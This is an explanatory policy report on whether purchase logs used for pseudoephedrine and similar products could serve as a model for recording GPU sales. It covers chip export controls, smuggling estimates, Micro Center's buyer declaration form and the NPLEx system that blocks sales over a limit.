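# Purchase logs for medicines, guns and chemicals as models for GPU sales records

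## Why record GPU buyers, and what a purchase log consists of

Engineers first designed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images on a screen, but these chips now also train and run AI models. Almost anyone can buy one in a shop. Sales of some other products with both ordinary and dangerous uses are more restricted. Depending on the product and the country, sellers of guns, chemicals used in home-made explosives, or cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine (which people use to make methamphetamine) may have to record the buyer's identity, limit the quantity sold, or report suspicious orders. A purchase log is a record the seller makes at the sale of who bought what, how much and when. Researchers have proposed comparable records for AI chips, and the older logs are the closest thing to a test of that idea.

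Nvidia, the leading maker, sells GPUs in two main forms. Gamers, video editors and hobbyists buy consumer GPUs, such as the RTX 5090, on a card or inside a PC. Data-center GPUs, such as the H100 or the newer B200, come in servers, with fast links that let thousands of chips work on one model. Data-center GPUs also cost far more. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). That works out at about $34,000 a chip. Data-center AI chips are also rare. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts them at about 1 in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022.

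US export rules identify advanced chips by total performance, performance density, or whether the seller markets them for data centers, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). These criteria do not cleanly separate consumer chips from data center chips. In mid-2025, traders in China were openly advertising the RTX 5090, a consumer card, on social media alongside the H100 and H200, and the news article *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* counts all three as restricted.

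### Export controls and the smuggling estimates

One reason to record who buys GPUs is that the United States forbids selling the best ones to some buyers. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. However, the government has allowed sales of the H200 to China since December 2025, though Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have arrived under the new licenses.

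The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's legal summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion (the movement of a lawfully sold product to a forbidden user, use or country). The rule also covers chips that never enter China. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting around the controls by renting computing power in third countries. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the output of 760 H100s. Because this requirement depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction, its records on the customer are legally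 significant.

Sellers often know less than that standard might suggest. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that it could be diverted at every handover. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses government, trade and corporate records to trace routes into China, which include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

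*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the latest estimate of the total that has a published method. Its median estimate is that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median number of actual chips is lower, about 466,000, because a B200 counts as more than one H100.

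Epoch AI estimated the same flow from both the export side and the Chinese side. For the export estimate, it added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them for error and for chips that may never have arrived, then scaled up for undetected smuggling. For the Chinese estimate, it multiplied the number of gray-market vendors (between 38 and 150 for 2024) by the chips each one sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), and added an allowance for chips that bypass the vendors. Both estimates used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input. The export estimate had a median of 530,000 and the Chinese estimate 700,000, and the headline figure is a weighted blend of the two.

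Epoch AI's estimate depends heavily on a guess that about a quarter of diversion is discovered. It based this partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and concedes that it cannot tell from the evidence whether the true share is nearer 10% or 80%. Other estimates are similar, however. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had estimated that about 140,000 chips were diverted in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000.

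Customs figures offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz interprets this gap as a sign of smuggling in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That figure measures power draw, so it is hard to compare with a chip count. The paper also grants that part of the customs mismatch is innocent, because the same trade code covers ordinary servers and because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it shipped them.

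Epoch AI's data suggests that shops handled little of the documented volume, nearly all of which moved as servers sold by the thousand to companies. Two cases, the indictment of Supermicro employees and the chips allegedly missing from Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. A college student accounts for six chips. The data may undercount small sales, since large schemes attract more attention and reporters have found dozens of small dealers in China, many with only dozens of chips to sell in a month.

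### Computing power that nobody has counted

The other worry is about large stocks of chips that no authority knows exist. If two governments agree to limit the training of very large AI models, each will want to be sure that the other is not training one in secret. Scher and Thiergart argue that they can be sure only if nearly all AI chips are accounted for and verifiably being used for something else. Millions of such chips were already in use when they wrote, and they knew of no central record. They prefer counting chips to searching for secret data centers, because a state could hide a cluster of 5,000 chips fairly easily, and 20 such clusters linked over long distances might be able to train the same model as a single site with 100,000.

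Smaller quantities of GPUs also become worth counting over time, because better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. Scher and Thiergart used an estimate that this requirement was falling to about a third each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

Whether this reasoning extends to gaming cards depends on how well scattered hardware can train a model. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues called massively decentralized training technically infeasible but warned that nothing fundamental ruled out linking many gaming GPUs. By 2026, start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Those models are still small compared with leading ones. Scher and Thiergart expect that informers or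 intelligence agencies would notice any very large pool of consumer cards.

Some misuse doesn't require a large number of GPUs. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat model with one GPU and $200. Someone buying a single GPU would not stand out in any plausible purchase log.

### What the registry proposals ask for

A chip registry is a proposed central record of who owns each advanced AI chip and where it is. Published versions differ on who must report. Sastry and colleagues describe a ledger to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Each chip would have a unique identifier, so that auditors could detect diversion and assign liability for it. Scher and Thiergart would have owners report instead. Data-center operators would register their chips and where they hold them, and each sale would require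 an update with the new owner and location. Inspectors would then visit to look for a random sample of the listed chips. Ansari's version follows each chip from factory to destruction, modeled on the accounts states keep for nuclear material.

Ansari thinks a registry would need engineering work but no fundamental research. Scher and Thiergart think one could start within a year, though they assume political will on the scale of the US response to the September 11 attacks. Fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, so new chips are much easier to register than those already sold.

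US lawmakers have proposed something narrower. The Chip Security Act, still a bill at the end of October 2026, would require advanced chips to have a location-checking mechanism before they are exported. As introduced in 2025, it would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. This reporting duty resembles a suspicious-transaction report, which is a notice about a sale that looks wrong. A seller can send one without logging every buyer.

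Sastry and colleagues are most cautious about privacy. They ask how a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse a registry, and suggest limiting it to particular chips, or to volumes of chips, where individuals have less of a privacy interest. They would also exclude consumer-scale hardware from many of the other controls they discuss. As a precedent, they cite the rule that American businesses must report cash payments of more than $10,000 to the tax authority, including sums split across related transactions. A similar threshold for GPUs would exempt someone buying one card for a gaming PC but cover someone buying 500, who would then have a reason to split the order among many buyers.

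### The six parts of a purchase log

Suppose Marta Lind buys one RTX 5090 at a computer shop in Dayton, Ohio. The designer of a log for that sale has to decide six things.

1. Which products and quantities trigger a record. If the rule covers every card above a set performance, Marta's one card opens an entry. If it starts at ten cards a month, the clerk writes nothing down, and a buyer who wants forty can send five friends for eight each, a practice called smurfing. Nvidia has a size trigger of its own: Epoch AI cites a $120 million order, arranged by a broker for a Chinese appliance company, that was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff.

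2. What identifies the buyer. The clerk could take Marta's word for her name, or copy the number from her driver's license. The shop could also have her sign a purchaser declaration, which states her identity, what the card is for and a promise such as not to export it. (The US computer chain Micro Center already uses a form with some GPU buyers.) A checked ID ties the sale to a real person, but that person may be a straw purchaser, who buys in her own name for someone who wants to stay off the record.

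3. What identifies the item. "One RTX 5090" is enough for counting cards and useless for recognizing one. If the clerk scans the serial number and police find the card in a warehouse a year later, they can run a trace, following the number from maker to wholesaler to shop to Marta. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers will not withstand a determined adversary. They would rather have a secret key inside the chip, or use tiny physical irregularities as a fingerprint.

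4. Who holds the record. It can sit on the shop's own computer, where a search means a phone call to Dayton and where it may disappear if the shop closes. Or the shop can send a copy to an agency or contractor that keeps sales from many shops in one searchable store, a pooled database. Searches are then quick, and so is theft. Sastry and colleagues note that concentrated stores of this kind attract bad actors.

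5. Who may search it, and on what grounds. A detective holding a seized card wants the name behind one serial number. If the detective already suspects Marta, the request is for everything she has bought. An export-control analyst with no suspect at all might want the name of everyone in Ohio who bought more than five cards this year, which means going through the purchases of a great many people who did nothing wrong. A law can allow the first search freely, demand a warrant for the second and forbid the third.

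6. Whether anything can stop the sale. Sastry and colleagues' ledger is for auditors, who read it afterwards. A log can instead drive a real-time block, an electronic check that refuses the sale if it would take the buyer over a legal limit. But to refuse Marta a card because she bought one across town that morning, the till needs an ID that both shops recorded in the same way and a store of records that both can reach. A block on cumulative purchases therefore depends on how the designer settled the buyer's identity and the custody of the record.

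A purchase log shows who bought a GPU, but not where it is now. If Marta buys a card and resells it online, the log still correctly lists her as the buyer.

The same gap exists at a much larger scale. Nvidia knew that Megaspeed had its chips, but when it audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, it could find only about 86,000 of the 136,000, Grunewald reports, and two of the eight data-center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The dispute is about where the chips went. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know this after the first export.

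Finding a chip takes a separate step. Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET reviewed five kinds of methods and judged only two good enough to use: sending an inspector, and timing how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and trusted servers, which limits how far away the chip can be. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining the timing method with a central registry, so that regulators have a list to check the locations against. Scher and Thiergart's registry would stay current by recording the new owner and location at every resale. A data-center company can have its compliance staff report these changes, but Marta, selling to a stranger for cash, has little reason to report them.

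## What electronics shops already ask of GPU buyers

Around the end of September 2026, a customer at the Micro Center in Tustin, California, bought a PC with an RTX 5090. Before the sale, the store manager had the customer fill out an "Advanced Computing Product Purchaser Declaration" and scanned a driver's license. The customer posted the form on Reddit, and hardware news sites were reporting it by October 2.

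According to Ernicke's *RTX 5090 nur mit Ausweis*, buyers enter their full name, address, phone number and email address, followed by the end user, where they will install the system and what they intend to use it for. *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026), from the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网), reports that the name must be the legal one and that buyers give the last three details only if somebody else will use the machine. WinFuture's *US-Irrsinn* (2026) instead reports that every buyer gives a location and a purpose.

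Under the heading "NO EXPORT – NO EXCEPTIONS", Micro Center says it will not sell to anyone who intends to export the product, or to resell or transfer it so that it leaves the United States. The buyer confirms that they are not a straw purchaser, and that either the PC is for their own personal or business use in the country or they have correctly named the real end user.

This promise is broader than the law. US export rules depend on the product, the destination, the user and the use, while the form rules out every destination. The card maker MSI sells the RTX 5090 in Europe and the rest of the Americas (MSI, 2025), but a Micro Center customer who moves to Canada with one breaks the promise. Selling the PC to a neighbor seems to be allowed. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* reports that the ban on resale applies to sales that cause the PC to leave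 the country. The article asks what happens if the neighbor or a thief then sells it abroad, and it's hard to see how the original buyer could be held to a promise about either.

The accounts conflict on serial numbers. The published form has no field for one, as WinFuture and 凤凰网 point out. But HardverFokusz's *Exporttilalom* (2026) reports that the store manager said the hardware could be traced by its serial number and that the buyer takes on criminal liability. Both accounts could be true if Micro Center's sales system stores the serial number separately and links it to the scanned license. The company had not answered questions from the news site Tom's Hardware when Jornal 24 Horas' *Loja nos EUA obriga cliente a assinar termo* (2026) covered the story, and Ernicke found no public notice about the form.

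Knowingly exporting a controlled card without a license is a crime whether or not the exporter has signed anything. A signature might still help a prosecutor, because it is evidence that the buyer knew the card was supposed to stay in the country.

It is also unclear how widely shops use such forms. The manager said the process was two days old, and nobody has confirmed that every Micro Center store follows it. WinFuture calls Micro Center the first US retailer to do this, but 凤凰网 mentions a customer who had to fill in a similar but longer form at another retailer in the summer of 2025.

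Some customers liked the form as a measure against scalpers, who buy scarce cards to resell at a markup, while others called it annoying or pointless, according to TechRadar's *Micro Center reportedly now makes you fill out a form*. WinFuture argued that the form would mostly irritate ordinary buyers, because large smuggling operations have long used other methods.

### Why the RTX 5090 is a controlled product

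Since late 2023, a consumer GPU has come under the US controls on advanced chips if its "total processing performance" is 4,800 or more. Chips marketed for data centers can qualify at lower totals. Total processing performance is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. The multiplication stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. BIS uses the same measure in its new rule on remote access.

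For the RTX 5090, Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. That figure relies on a shortcut that skips zeros in the data and doubles the apparent speed. The export rule ignores the shortcut, so the usable figure is 1,676 trillion, and 1,676 × 4 = 6,704. The same calculation from Nvidia's published figures for other products gives:

| GPU | Total processing performance | At or above 4,800? |
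|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | 3,602 | No |
| RTX 5090 D (made for China) | 4,750 | No |
| RTX 4090 | 5,284 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | Yes |
| H100 (data center) | 15,832 | Yes |

Nvidia evidently designed the 5090 D to fall just under the limit. An RTX 5090 has about 42% of an H100's performance on this measure, though it lacks the H100's fast links.

A shop that required paperwork only for cards above this threshold would therefore need it for just one or two gaming models at present. That number could grow if gaming cards get faster and the threshold stays the same. A successor to the RTX 5080 would have to be a third faster to cross it.

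### The Commerce Department's guidance of May 2025

According to WinFuture, the hardware site VideoCardz thinks Micro Center is following government guidance from May 2025. BIS published that guidance, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), on May 13 to make companies more aware of how smugglers obtain advanced chips. It covers the chips and products that contain them.

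According to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted industry guidance on preventing diversion*, BIS warns about tactics such as shipping goods through a third country, disguising the end user and misusing data centers. BIS also suggests checks, including when the customer was incorporated, who owns it, and whether its data center can run the hardware. The incorporation date matters because a company founded after October 2022, when the export controls began, may exist only to get around them.

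Lawyers describe the force of this guidance differently. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* calls the checks "recommended". Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* says firms must do heightened checks and avoid "self-blinding" (deliberately not finding out), since violations can lead to civil or criminal penalties.

These readings can be reconciled. The guidance is not a regulation, so a shop does not break the law merely by skipping one of the checks. But the export regulations forbid anyone, including a domestic retailer, to sell a controlled item knowing that the buyer will export it illegally, and they count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. If a clerk sells a card to a customer who has just mentioned a buyer in Shenzhen, the guidance makes it harder for the shop to argue later that it had no reason to be suspicious.

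So Micro Center has a reason to ask questions, even though no rule appears to require this particular form. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) agrees, and Ernicke suggests that the chain is being cautious. A signed declaration gives the shop some evidence that it asked, but it would be a weak defense if staff had ignored an obvious warning sign.

However, the guidance is poorly suited to retail sales. Crowell's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* says it is addressed to exporters, and the guidance's checks are mostly about companies. Someone buying a gaming PC has no incorporation date or data center to check. The fields for end user, place of installation and intended use look like questions an exporter would ask a corporate customer, shortened for walk-in buyers. An exporter can compare a company's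 answers with public records or visit the site, but a shop clerk has no practical way to check an answer like "my apartment, for games".

### What other sellers do

MSI asks for less in its US online shop. Before it releases an order, the customer has to click "I Acknowledge & Certify" under an export compliance statement, which begins with a promise that the customer is the actual end user or is authorized to act for them. The statement appears even on the page for a power supply, the *MPG Ai1600TS PCIE5*, so it is probably a template for the whole shop rather than one written for restricted GPUs. An online order also produces a name, a delivery address and a payment record. But a click is weaker evidence than a signature next to a scanned license, because it is harder to show who clicked or that they read the statement.

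In spring 2025, a shop in Osaka put up a sign saying it would sell the RTX 5090 and 5080 only for use in Japan. PC Gamer's *A Japanese retailer is only selling RTX 5090 and RTX 5080 GPUs* doubted that the shop could enforce this, since it was unlikely to ask for proof of residence and a resident could buy a card and hand it to a tourist outside. The shop was probably trying to protect its supply rather than comply with export law. The sign covered the RTX 5080, which is below the US threshold, and TechSpot reported that Japanese retailers wanted to keep scarce stock for domestic customers.

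Japanese shops had already tried to make these purchases less profitable by refusing tax-free sales of the cards. Tourists kept buying them at full price because the cards sold for so much more in China. A smuggler who could profit from the same price gap would have the same reason to fill in a form.

Micro Center had already limited purchases during the GPU shortage of 2021, when it allowed each customer one graphics card every 30 days and gave vouchers only to buyers with a state-issued driver's license or ID card. It rejected both the passport and the foreign license of one student from abroad. In *RTX 5090 & 5080 Launch FAQs* (2025), a thread that the chain's staff run on its customer forum, JS_MC confirmed that rejecting the passport was correct. A GPU log that accepted only state ID would also shut out lawful buyers like this student.

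Scalpers responded to the early queues by paying people to stand in line and buy for them, according to a staff post in *RTX 5090 & 5080 Launch FAQs*. This is smurfing with straw purchasers, even though the only reward was the markup on a gaming card. Micro Center switched to a random draw and gave those selected ten minutes to claim a card. Paying someone to wait no longer guaranteed a purchase, so hired buyers became less useful.

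The chain dropped the 30-day limit on April 1, 2022, as JS_MC (2022) announced. A customer soon complained that the website still refused a reservation at any store because of a purchase in the previous 30 days, and an employee admitted that the system might be limiting people incorrectly. The reservation system must therefore have been checking each customer's recent purchases before accepting an order, which is a real-time block, though only within one company.

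When the RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025, Micro Center again limited sales to one per customer, in stores only. The announcement did not define "customer." On the forum thread *What is a 'customer' according to Micro Center?*, someone asked whether both spouses could buy a card, or whether the limit applied to the address or the credit card. The only reply was a guess that the limit was per household. The ambiguity hardly matters for a launch-day promotion, but a legal limit would have to resolve it. Counting by person would let a family of four buy four cards, while counting by address would treat unrelated roommates as one buyer.

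### The declaration as a purchase log

Suppose Marta Lind had bought her RTX 5090 at a Micro Center and filled in the declaration. The six parts of a log then look like this:

1. **Products and quantities.** A single RTX 5090 triggers the form, alone or inside a PC, so Marta gains nothing by splitting a larger order into small ones. She can avoid the form by going to a shop that doesn't use one.

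2. **The buyer.** Staff scan her license. If she is a straw purchaser, she also has to sign a false statement, and that may put off some people whom a smuggler would otherwise hire for a small fee.

3. **The item.** The form records a type of product and not a particular card, so it can't support a trace on its own.

4. **Who holds the record.** The form is Micro Center's own, and the chain has not announced how long it keeps the forms and license scans or whether it passes them to anyone.

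5. **Who may search it.** There are no published terms for this either. Nothing suggests that the forms go into a pooled database, so an investigator would have to know, or guess, that Marta shopped at Micro Center before asking for her form.

6. **Stopping the sale.** Staff can turn Marta away if she refuses to sign or says she plans to export the card. They can't tell whether she is lying. Two customers told TechSpot's source, the Reddit thread, that Micro Center refuses to sell an RTX 5090 to anyone who has ever bought one there. If so, the chain is also running a lifetime limit of one, which would do more against bulk buying than any promise on the form.

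The form is most likely to deter people who are not really smugglers, such as a tourist who didn't know about the restriction or a student asked by a friend to bring a card home. An organized buyer can sign it and leave with the card. Checking IDs and limiting purchases together would constrain that buyer, because each extra card would require another person with another license.

Smugglers might also not bother with shops because of the number of buyers they would need. On October 1, 2026, US prosecutors announced the arrest of a California business owner accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. Ernicke mentions the case but says it has no known link to Micro Center's form. The RTX 5090 was selling for about $7,000 in early October, so smuggling $300 million worth of those cards would take about 43,000 willing buyers under a limit of one card each.

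Micro Center may not have used the form for long. By October 15, it had reclassified the RTX 5090 as "Not Carried" and many of its stores had sold out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 disappears from Micro Center*, which linked this to rumors that Nvidia was halting production. *The RTX 5090 Has Vanished from NVIDIA's Marketplace* (Schroth, 2026) reported the next day that the card had also disappeared from Nvidia's own online marketplace. If the manager in Tustin was right about when the process began, Micro Center had by then been collecting declarations for little more than two weeks.

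## Pseudoephedrine: ID logs with purchase limits

Anyone who buys cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine in the United States has to show photo ID, and the store logs the sale. Pseudoephedrine clears a blocked nose, but small illegal labs also turn it into methamphetamine. Police reported more than 24,000 "lab incidents" in 2004, including dumpsites and seized glassware as well as working labs, according to *Drug Control* (2013), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Oklahoma passed the first state law in 2004, requiring ID, a log and storage behind the counter. More than 30 states had followed by November 2005. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which became law in March 2006, set similar rules nationwide.

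### One sale under the 2005 Act

Suppose Marta Lind, the GPU buyer in the earlier examples, catches a cold and goes to a pharmacy for pseudoephedrine. The store has to keep it behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. The clerk asks for photo ID and records the product, the quantity, Marta's name and address, and the date and time, and Marta signs. A notice by the log warns that a false entry can mean up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. These steps come from eCFR's *Retail Sale of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products*, the online text of the federal rules, as of June 2026. The only sale that needs no entry is a single package with at most 60 milligrams of pseudoephedrine, which is one or two tablets.

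The clerk must check that the name in the log matches the ID, but the rules for stores don't require the same check for the address. The log also doesn't identify individual boxes, so police who find empty packets at a lab can't use it to trace them to a buyer.

The Act also limits quantities, and the limits depend on who is selling:

| Who the limit binds | Per day | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Store | 3.6 g | None |
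| Mail-order seller or market stall | 3.6 g | 7.5 g |
| Buyer, counting all sellers | None | 9 g |

The Drug Enforcement Administration's *General Information Regarding the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005* (2006) converts these amounts into tablets. The daily limit is 146 tablets of the common 30-milligram size, and the buyer's 30-day limit is 366. An adult taking the maximum dose of eight tablets a day would need 240 over 30 days, so the limits should rarely restrict a patient buying for one person.

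DEA's *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006) confirms that ordinary stores have no 30-day sales limit. A pharmacy could sell Marta 3.6 grams a day from Monday to Wednesday without exceeding its daily limit, but Marta would be committing a crime if she knowingly bought all 10.8 grams. Federal law thus relied on buyers to observe the monthly limit, although they had a motive to break it.

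If Marta orders by mail, the seller must get a copy of her ID before shipping and check her name and address against it. The seller sends the DEA a monthly report instead of keeping a logbook, and the report includes the medicine's lot number.

Stores have to keep each log entry for at least two years, either on the premises or, if they notify the DEA, at one central location. They also have to train everyone who hands over the medicine or takes payment for it. To sell the medicine, each store must certify to the DEA every year that it has trained them and understands the rules. The certificate costs $21 but is free for pharmacies already registered with the DEA.

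The Act let the Attorney General write the detailed privacy rules but fixed their main terms. The DEA and state and local police may see the log, but nobody may open, use or share it except to enforce the drug law or help with a product recall. A pharmacy therefore can't use it to send Marta advertisements, and police aren't supposed to use it to find out where she was on the night of a burglary. The privacy rule doesn't require police to have a warrant or a particular suspect. A store that gives them records in good faith is immune from civil lawsuits unless it was grossly negligent or did something wrong on purpose.

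### Why separate logs could not enforce a monthly limit

Suppose Marta buys 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine at each of three pharmacies in one afternoon. Each clerk checks her ID, records the sale accurately and stays within the daily limit, which applies to each seller separately. Her combined purchases exceed the 30-day limit, but no single log shows this. To find out, an officer would have to visit all three pharmacies, copy their logs and add up her purchases, and by then she would already have the tablets.

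An electronic log enforces a purchase limit only if it adds up a customer's purchases before the sale. In October 2010, the pharmacy chain CVS agreed to pay $75 million in civil penalties and give up $2.6 million in profits over sales of pseudoephedrine in California and Nevada. According to the Justice Department's announcement, CVS had introduced an electronic logbook in 2007, but the system didn't stop a customer from making several purchases on the same day. Buyers for methamphetamine producers noticed, and some returned to its stores repeatedly. CVS fixed the problem only after it learned of the investigation.

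CVS's own log contained the earlier purchases, so the company had the information it needed to refuse these sales. Prosecutors could use the same entries as evidence against it. Any retailer that logs GPU buyers without checking the log runs a similar risk, because the records can later show that the retailer had reason to be suspicious.

### How NPLEx blocks a sale

The National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx) is a pooled database that performs this check across companies and states. The credit-reporting company Equifax runs it, and makers of the medicine have paid for it as a way to keep their products available without a prescription. If Marta's pharmacy uses NPLEx, the sale goes like this:

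1. The clerk scans or types in the details from her ID, along with the product and quantity.
2. The system looks up her purchases at every participating store, including those in other states.
3. It adds the new purchase to her total for the day and for the previous 30 days.
4. If either total would exceed the legal limit, the clerk gets a message to stop the sale. Otherwise the sale goes ahead and the system records it.
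5. The clerk can usually override a block in special circumstances, such as when a customer threatens violence. The system records the override.

For example, suppose Marta buys 3.6 grams on March 1 and another 3.6 on March 10. If she tries to buy 2.4 grams on March 20, NPLEx blocks the sale because it would bring her 30-day total to 9.6 grams. On April 1 the same purchase would go through, because the March 1 purchase has left the 30-day window and her total would be 6 grams.

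States can program in stricter rules. The Illinois General Assembly set a limit of 7.5 grams in 30 days, while Washington uses the federal limit of 9 grams, according to the Washington State Department of Health. Some states also block buyers who are too young or have a conviction for making methamphetamine.

A 30-day window makes sense for medicine because people use it up. A GPU lasts for years, so a buyer who bought one a month would still have twelve after a year. A comparable GPU limit would have to cover purchases over a much longer period, and shops or agencies would have to keep the records for at least that long.

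Equifax's *NPLEx* reports that 38 states use the system to comply with their own laws and that it is used voluntarily in New York and California. The company estimates that NPLEx tracks about 80% of US pseudoephedrine sales, more than 120,000 transactions a day. In Mississippi, every seller has had to participate since October 1, 2025, according to the drugstore trade group NACDS (2025).

Equifax says NPLEx had blocked the sale of more than 29 million grams by the end of 2016. More detailed figures are older. In 2011, the system recorded about 15.5 million purchases and 435,000 blocks in 11 states, or about one block for every 36 purchases, according to data that GAO obtained from the operator at the time. The ratio was similar in the first seven months of 2012, with 18.7 million purchases and 500,000 blocks in 17 states.

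These figures show that the software blocks sales over the limit, but they don't measure how much methamphetamine production it prevented. Some of the people it stopped were probably parents who had lost count while buying for a sick family. Others may have sent a friend to buy from another pharmacy. The total could also understate the block's effect, because NPLEx can't count people who knew about the block and so never tried to exceed the limit.

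Police can search the records through a website instead of collecting logbooks. They can also set an alert for a person. One Tennessee task force did this for a suspect, received an email when he or she bought pseudoephedrine, and found that the suspect had sold it to a methamphetamine cook in Mississippi. In Iowa, officers who had found a lab used the records to estimate how much pseudoephedrine the suspects had bought and to work out which stores might have video of them. Equifax also offers live monitoring of up to five stores and software for finding groups of people who buy together.

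Blocking sales makes one kind of investigation harder. Indiana and Tennessee previously had systems that let people exceed the limit and then reported them. Each excess purchase was a crime, so police could arrest the buyer or ask for a warrant to search the home. After the switch to NPLEx, suspects stayed under the limit and police had to find other evidence. The designer of a GPU log would face the same choice between blocking sales over the limit and letting them go through so police can track the cards. Letting them go through is risky if police are slow, since a GPU can leave the country in a suitcase the same day.

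### Fewer domestic labs

Lab incidents fell from more than 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, and officials gave most of the credit to the sales restrictions. The best estimate of the restrictions' actual effect is smaller. It comes from Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, who used the fact that 35 states introduced their laws at different times between 2004 and 2006. Their basic model, for each state and month, was:

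labs found = β × law in force + state effect + month effect + error

The state effect accounts for lasting differences, such as Missouri having more labs than Vermont. The month effect accounts for changes that hit every state at once. β is the change in a state's labs after its law took effect, compared with states that had no law yet. When the model also allowed each state its own trend, the laws reduced the number of labs found by 36%, or about 5 a month from an average of 13.9.

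The number of labs that could make less than two ounces in a batch fell by 32%, and the number that could make two to eight ounces fell by 54%. The number of larger labs fell by an estimated 22%, but this estimate was not statistically significant. Weighting the labs by size, Dobkin and colleagues estimated that production capacity within a state fell by 26%.

Nobody can count hidden labs, so the study counts those that police discovered. This could understate the laws' effect, because some police departments used the new logs to decide which homes to visit. If a law halved the number of labs but made each remaining lab 10% more likely to be found, discoveries would fall by only 45%. Several national chains also complicated the study by planning to apply the restrictions in all their stores around August 2005, including in states without a law. The results were similar when the researchers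 looked only at the 22 states that had acted earlier.

However, the study doesn't show how much the log contributed. States usually introduced purchase limits, ID checks and storage behind the counter at about the same time, and only 24 of the 35 states required a log. Part of the effect may have come from moving the boxes out of shoplifters' reach. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed 26 studies and found that nearly all had the same weakness, because they evaluated whole packages of rules rather than each rule separately.

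The fall in labs was valuable in itself, because labs catch fire, poison buildings and injure children. The DEA also spent more than $142 million cleaning them up in the decade from 2002. But the fall did not last everywhere.

### Smurfing and the return of the labs

By 2010, lab incidents had more than doubled from their low point, to over 15,000. Officials attributed the increase to smurfing and to a new production method that needed less pseudoephedrine and only a plastic bottle.

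The bottle method weakened the purchase limits even when buyers obeyed them, because it let people do more with the amount they could legally buy. Better training methods would weaken a GPU quota in the same way.

Smurfing was profitable because a box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100. Organizers recruited students, homeless people, the elderly and their own relatives to buy the boxes. NPLEx did not block these buyers, because each of them stayed under the limit.

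The three states that had used electronic tracking the longest all saw their lab counts climb:

| State | Tracking began | Lab incidents, 2004 | 2007 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,326 |

The true rise may have been larger, because federal money for cleaning up labs ran out for much of 2011 and police had less reason to report them. GAO concluded that tracking had not reduced lab incidents. The counts fit that conclusion, but they are weak evidence about the effect of tracking, because states with growing problems were more likely to adopt it and the comparison doesn't show how many labs they would have had without it. The bottle method also produced many tiny labs, so the number of labs could rise faster than the amount of methamphetamine they made.

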